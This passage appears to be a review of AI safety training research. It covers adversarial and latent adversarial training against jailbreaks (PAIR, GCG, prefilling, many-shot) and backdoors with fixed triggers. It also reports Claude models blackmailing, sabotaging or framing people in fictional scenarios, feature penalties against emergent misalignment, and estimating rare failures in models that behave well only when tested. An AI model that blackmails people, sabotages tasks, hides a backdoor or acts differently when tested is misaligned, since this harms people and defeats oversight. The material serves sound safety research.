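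The researchers trained the original classifier on 166,210 labeled examples. Contractors then wrote descriptions of injuries that it misclassified, and GPT-3 paraphrased them. In the last round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on data that included the new failures, keeping the total number of examples the same.

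Contractors using the tool needed 26 minutes on average to fool the final classifier, up from 13 minutes for the original. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. At that rate, a contractor with the tool could still find about 18 failures in the final classifier in an eight-hour day.

A test on ordinary stories showed no such difference. Each classifier missed two or three of the test's 2,447 injurious sentences. Their remaining failures were too rare among ordinary stories for random sampling to distinguish the classifiers.

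Attacks that fooled the final classifier worked almost as well on the earlier ones, so its failures were mostly old ones that adversarial training hadn't fixed rather than new ones it had created. The contractors' later finds also tended to be milder, with injuries implied rather than described, but members of the research team found more explicit ones by searching differently. The longer search times therefore reflect these contractors and their methods, not attackers in general.

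### Perturbing internal states instead of prompts

*Latent adversarial training* applies the attack to the model's internal states. A program runs a training prompt and adds to the states partway through the network whichever change, up to a fixed length, makes the answer worst. It then adjusts the weights so that the model answers well despite the change. Gradient descent can search internal states directly, which takes much less compute than trying different tokens.

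To see how this could help with unfamiliar prompts, suppose a model's internal state is a single number, which is 3 for every harmful request in the training data and 0 for every harmless one. The model refuses when the number exceeds a threshold, and a threshold of 2.5 fits the data perfectly. If the attack can move the number by up to 2, it will turn a 3 into a 1, and training has to lower the threshold below 1. The model will then also refuse a new kind of harmful request that produces a 1.5, even though no training prompt produced that value. A request that produces a 0.5 may still get an answer.

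Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used the method to remove backdoors and to make models resist kinds of attack held out of training, without needing inputs that triggered the failures. Their attack pushed the model away from the right answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead pushed it toward a specific harmful answer. This kind of attack requires both a harmful and a harmless answer to every training prompt.

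Their training data contained plain harmful requests but none of the attack prompts used in the tests. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of six attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Figures for the trained models are averages over three training runs.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With perturbed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
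| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Optimized text, AutoPrompt method | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Optimized text, GCG method | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Perturbing the states helped against every attack that still worked after refusal training. The version in the last column also perturbed the token embeddings, the network's first representation of the text, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from the deeper layers. This version took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone and lowered the score on a test of general knowledge from 63.9 to 61.3 percent. To protect ordinary behavior, the researchers added a KL penalty on harmless chats, which is another penalty on proxy prompts.

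Sheshadri and colleagues still found prompts by hand that got around the training. The method's reach depends on the prompts that supply the starting states, the layers attacked, the size of δ and the quality of the search. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used a setup for comparison in which the search for each perturbation took 16 steps at four points in the network. A search that short may miss the worst perturbation, and an unfamiliar prompt may produce a state outside the range the attack explored.

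Backdoors are a harder test because the developer doesn't know the trigger. Hubinger's group had earlier found that ordinary adversarial training could even strengthen a backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, without knowing the trigger, they removed backdoors more effectively by adding state perturbations to DPO than by using DPO alone. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains that this is possible in principle because a perturbation can activate a hidden failure that no example in the training data would reveal. The triggers in Sheshadri's experiment were fixed strings, such as "CalatheaOrnata", so the result doesn't extend to cryptographic backdoors.

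*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) moves the training data still further from the behavior developers want to prevent. It replaces harmful requests with statements from a personality questionnaire. The attack pushes the model's internal states toward agreeing with an undesirable statement, and training teaches the model to disagree anyway. Because the training data contain no harmful requests, any gain in safety on such requests would have to come from generalization.

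### Training on reasons

A developer can also change what the examples teach. Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in three fictional scenarios where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Without further training, it misbehaved 22 percent of the time.

| Further training data | Tokens | Misbehavior in the three scenarios |
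|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The small gain in the second row is surprising, because every example showed the model turning down an opportunity much like those in the test. The researchers generated the answers in the third and fourth rows by adding an instruction to the system prompt, for example to think carefully and respect human decisions. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned to reason this way without it.

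The advice data differed much more from the test, because a user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it, without using tools. Yet 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test.

The last two rows have the same score, but the models behaved differently elsewhere. In an automated audit covering a wider range of misbehavior, the model trained on advice did best overall, while training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misalignment in such audits. A developer using only the three scenarios could not have told the two models apart, and the training would have made the scenarios less useful as a warning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed a similar pattern. It was trained on artificial dilemmas of this kind and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations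 far from its training data.

It is less clear that the reasons themselves made the difference. Claude wrote the advice in several steps, and in the last one it revised each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped that revision, misbehavior rose from about 1 to 19 percent. The model that wrote the unrevised answers was also told to follow the constitution, so those answers probably contained ethical reasoning too, and the quality of the reasoning may matter more than whether it is present.

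Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well. The text was more like ordinary prose than conversation, and the stories were unrelated to blackmail. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. However, models did not fully adopt the new beliefs, as they gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

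Documents of this kind may influence which of many possible rules a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents about a specification of their intended behavior and then on examples. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on the specification.

Kutasov's team compared many datasets on the same three scenarios, so the best scores partly reflect selection. The separate audit reduces this problem, but it also covers a finite set of failures. The researchers say that a score of zero on their current tests does not guarantee safety in all situations.

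Seven months later, a statement of research plans from Anthropic's interpretability team was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment, with no error rate to compare with Kutasov's figures. It is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some data carried over well while other data raised test scores but improved little else. It is hard to know in advance which kind a dataset will be, and Lindsey writes that developers need interpretability partly to anticipate the effects of training.

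### Blocking features inside the network

If harmful behavior depends on a few features inside the network, a developer could try to keep those features from changing during training. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) applied this idea to emergent misalignment. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, an additional network that describes each internal state as a combination of a few features. Even the smallest autoencoder they tested had more than 60,000 features in total, so they needed a way to find the relevant ones.

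They ran 44 prompts through two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the original and one that had become broadly misaligned after training on incorrect financial advice. They looked for features whose average activity differed most between the two. To test which of these features cause misalignment, they then changed the features directly. They kept twenty that made the original model misbehave when pushed in one direction and improved the misaligned model when pushed in the other.

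They then trained the original model again, with a penalty on these features. For a feature k that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

average over answer tokens of [max(0, activity of k − activity of k in the original model)]²

If the activity rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the penalty is 0.09, and if it falls to 0.1, the penalty is zero. For features whose activity falls with misalignment, the penalty applies to decreases instead. All other features can change freely, which leaves the model room to learn its task.

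Without the penalty, 40 percent of the answers to a separate set of general prompts were misaligned. A moderate penalty cut this to 21 percent, and a penalty 100 times as strong cut it to 2.8 percent but made 12 percent of the answers incoherent. Training only the layers up to the penalized one reduced misalignment almost as much, from 38 to 3 percent, while incoherence stayed near its usual level.

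The 20 features from the financial experiment also worked when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained on six other kinds of harmful data, including bad legal advice and insecure code. With stronger penalties, the average reduction in misalignment reached 90 to 95 percent. At one strength, misalignment fell by 93 percent, while incoherent answers increased by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the training task fell by 4 percent. The method reduced misalignment more than a KL penalty did at a similar level of task performance. The training task was to give harmful answers in one domain, so a model that performed well on it still gave harmful answers in that domain.

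Kaczér's group had found almost no benefit from penalizing changes in internal states. One difference is that BLOCK-EM penalizes only selected features, and only in the harmful direction. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalized random features instead, or chose features by the size of the difference alone, misalignment fell less or not at all.

This dependence on selection is also a weakness, because every step of the selection uses a sample. The autoencoder learns its features from internal states produced by some collection of text. The comparison between the two models covers 44 prompts and one kind of harmful training. A feature that causes harm only on a very different prompt would show no difference there, so it would not be selected. The penalty applies only to answers in the training data. As expected, it reduced misalignment more on the 44 prompts than on the separate test prompts.

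Misalignment also returned with longer training, even under strong penalties. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer start at −3, a probability of 5 percent, and each pass through the data raises them by 3 through the listed features and by 1 through others. Without a penalty, the probability is 73 percent after one pass. If a penalty completely blocks the listed features, the probability is 12 percent after one pass but reaches 73 percent after four.

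Several tests support this explanation. The listed features belong to layer 20 of 32. Misalignment returned even when the researchers froze the later layers, so its return did not depend on those layers learning to work around the penalty. It disappeared when the researchers replaced the layer-20 state with the original model's state at each token of the answer. The harmful signal was therefore present at layer 20, in a form that the 20 features did not capture. A new search found more features at that layer that influenced misalignment, and adding them to the penalty kept the misalignment rate lower during long training.

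### Estimating failures that nobody has found

All of these methods leave some failures in place, and a developer would like to know how likely those failures are. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examines whether a network's internals can be used to estimate this likelihood when ordinary sampling finds no failure. ARC studies this problem partly because a model might behave well only when it detects that it is being trained or tested.

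The researchers chose a simple setting where they could check their answers. A small language model with one, two or four layers reads a random string of tokens and outputs its most likely next token. The task is to estimate how often that output is a particular token. The strings come from eight distributions, such as random hexadecimal digits or random English words, with each token drawn independently. The target tokens had true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which the researchers knew from drawing very large samples. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. In that many runs of ordinary sampling, an output with a probability of one in a million has a 6 percent chance of appearing at least once.

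Two of the methods apply importance sampling to inputs, whereas Angell and colleagues applied it to harmful answers. One raises the probability of each input token according to how much it seems to contribute to the target, treating positions separately. The other changes one token at a time in a long random walk and favors whole strings that bring the target closer.

The remaining two methods, which ARC calls *activation extrapolation*, don't need to find a case. The simpler one records how far the target's score falls short of the highest score, fits a bell curve to these gaps, and uses the curve to estimate the probability of a gap of zero. The other splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are independent. It can then combine the first part from one input with the second part from any other, so n real samples yield n² artificial ones.

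Suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusually high, and each is that high once in 1,000 inputs. Among 65,000 inputs, each part will be high about 65 times, but probably never both at once. Combining every first part with every second part gives 65² successes in 65,000² combinations, or one in a million. This estimate is right if the two parts are independent, even if the target never appears in the sample. If high values tend to occur together, the estimate is too low, and the sample may contain no sign of the error.

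ARC scored each estimate based on its ratio to the true probability. Both importance-sampling methods did better than the more elaborate extrapolation, and the simple bell curve was barely better than always giving the same estimate. The importance-sampling method that treats positions separately worked best for the smaller models, and the random walk worked best for the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. The ranking also varied considerably between the eight distributions.

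ARC is still interested in extrapolation because a search for inputs that produce a given output can't always succeed. For example, a model might compute a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input and is infeasible to reverse. Importance sampling would return zero for a chosen output because it couldn't find an input that produces it, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating all outputs as equally likely.

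A good estimate could also be used in training, where the weights would be adjusted to lower the estimated probability of failure. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, because the method has to find failures first, but with extrapolation it would be a new kind of training. ARC sees latent adversarial training as related to the extrapolation approach, since it also works without finding a prompt that causes the failure. In effect, it samples internal states by adding random noise to observed ones.

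These experiments are far from the conditions of a deployed chatbot. A filter could block a single dangerous token, but real harm usually takes a long answer or a series of actions. ARC suggests that a second model could judge whether a whole answer counts as a failure, but the experiments did not include this. The tokens in real prompts also aren't independent. Extrapolation could work with prompts from another language model, but one of the two importance-sampling methods requires independent tokens by definition.

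Any such estimate also applies only to the distribution of prompts that the developer chose. ARC proposes a distribution wide enough to give every prompt that could occur in real use at least a small probability. If some prompts were up to a million times as common in use as in this distribution, a developer who wanted fewer than one failure per million uses would have to show that the failure rate under the wide distribution is below one in a trillion. The rarest outputs in ARC's experiments had a probability of one in a billion, which is a thousand times higher.
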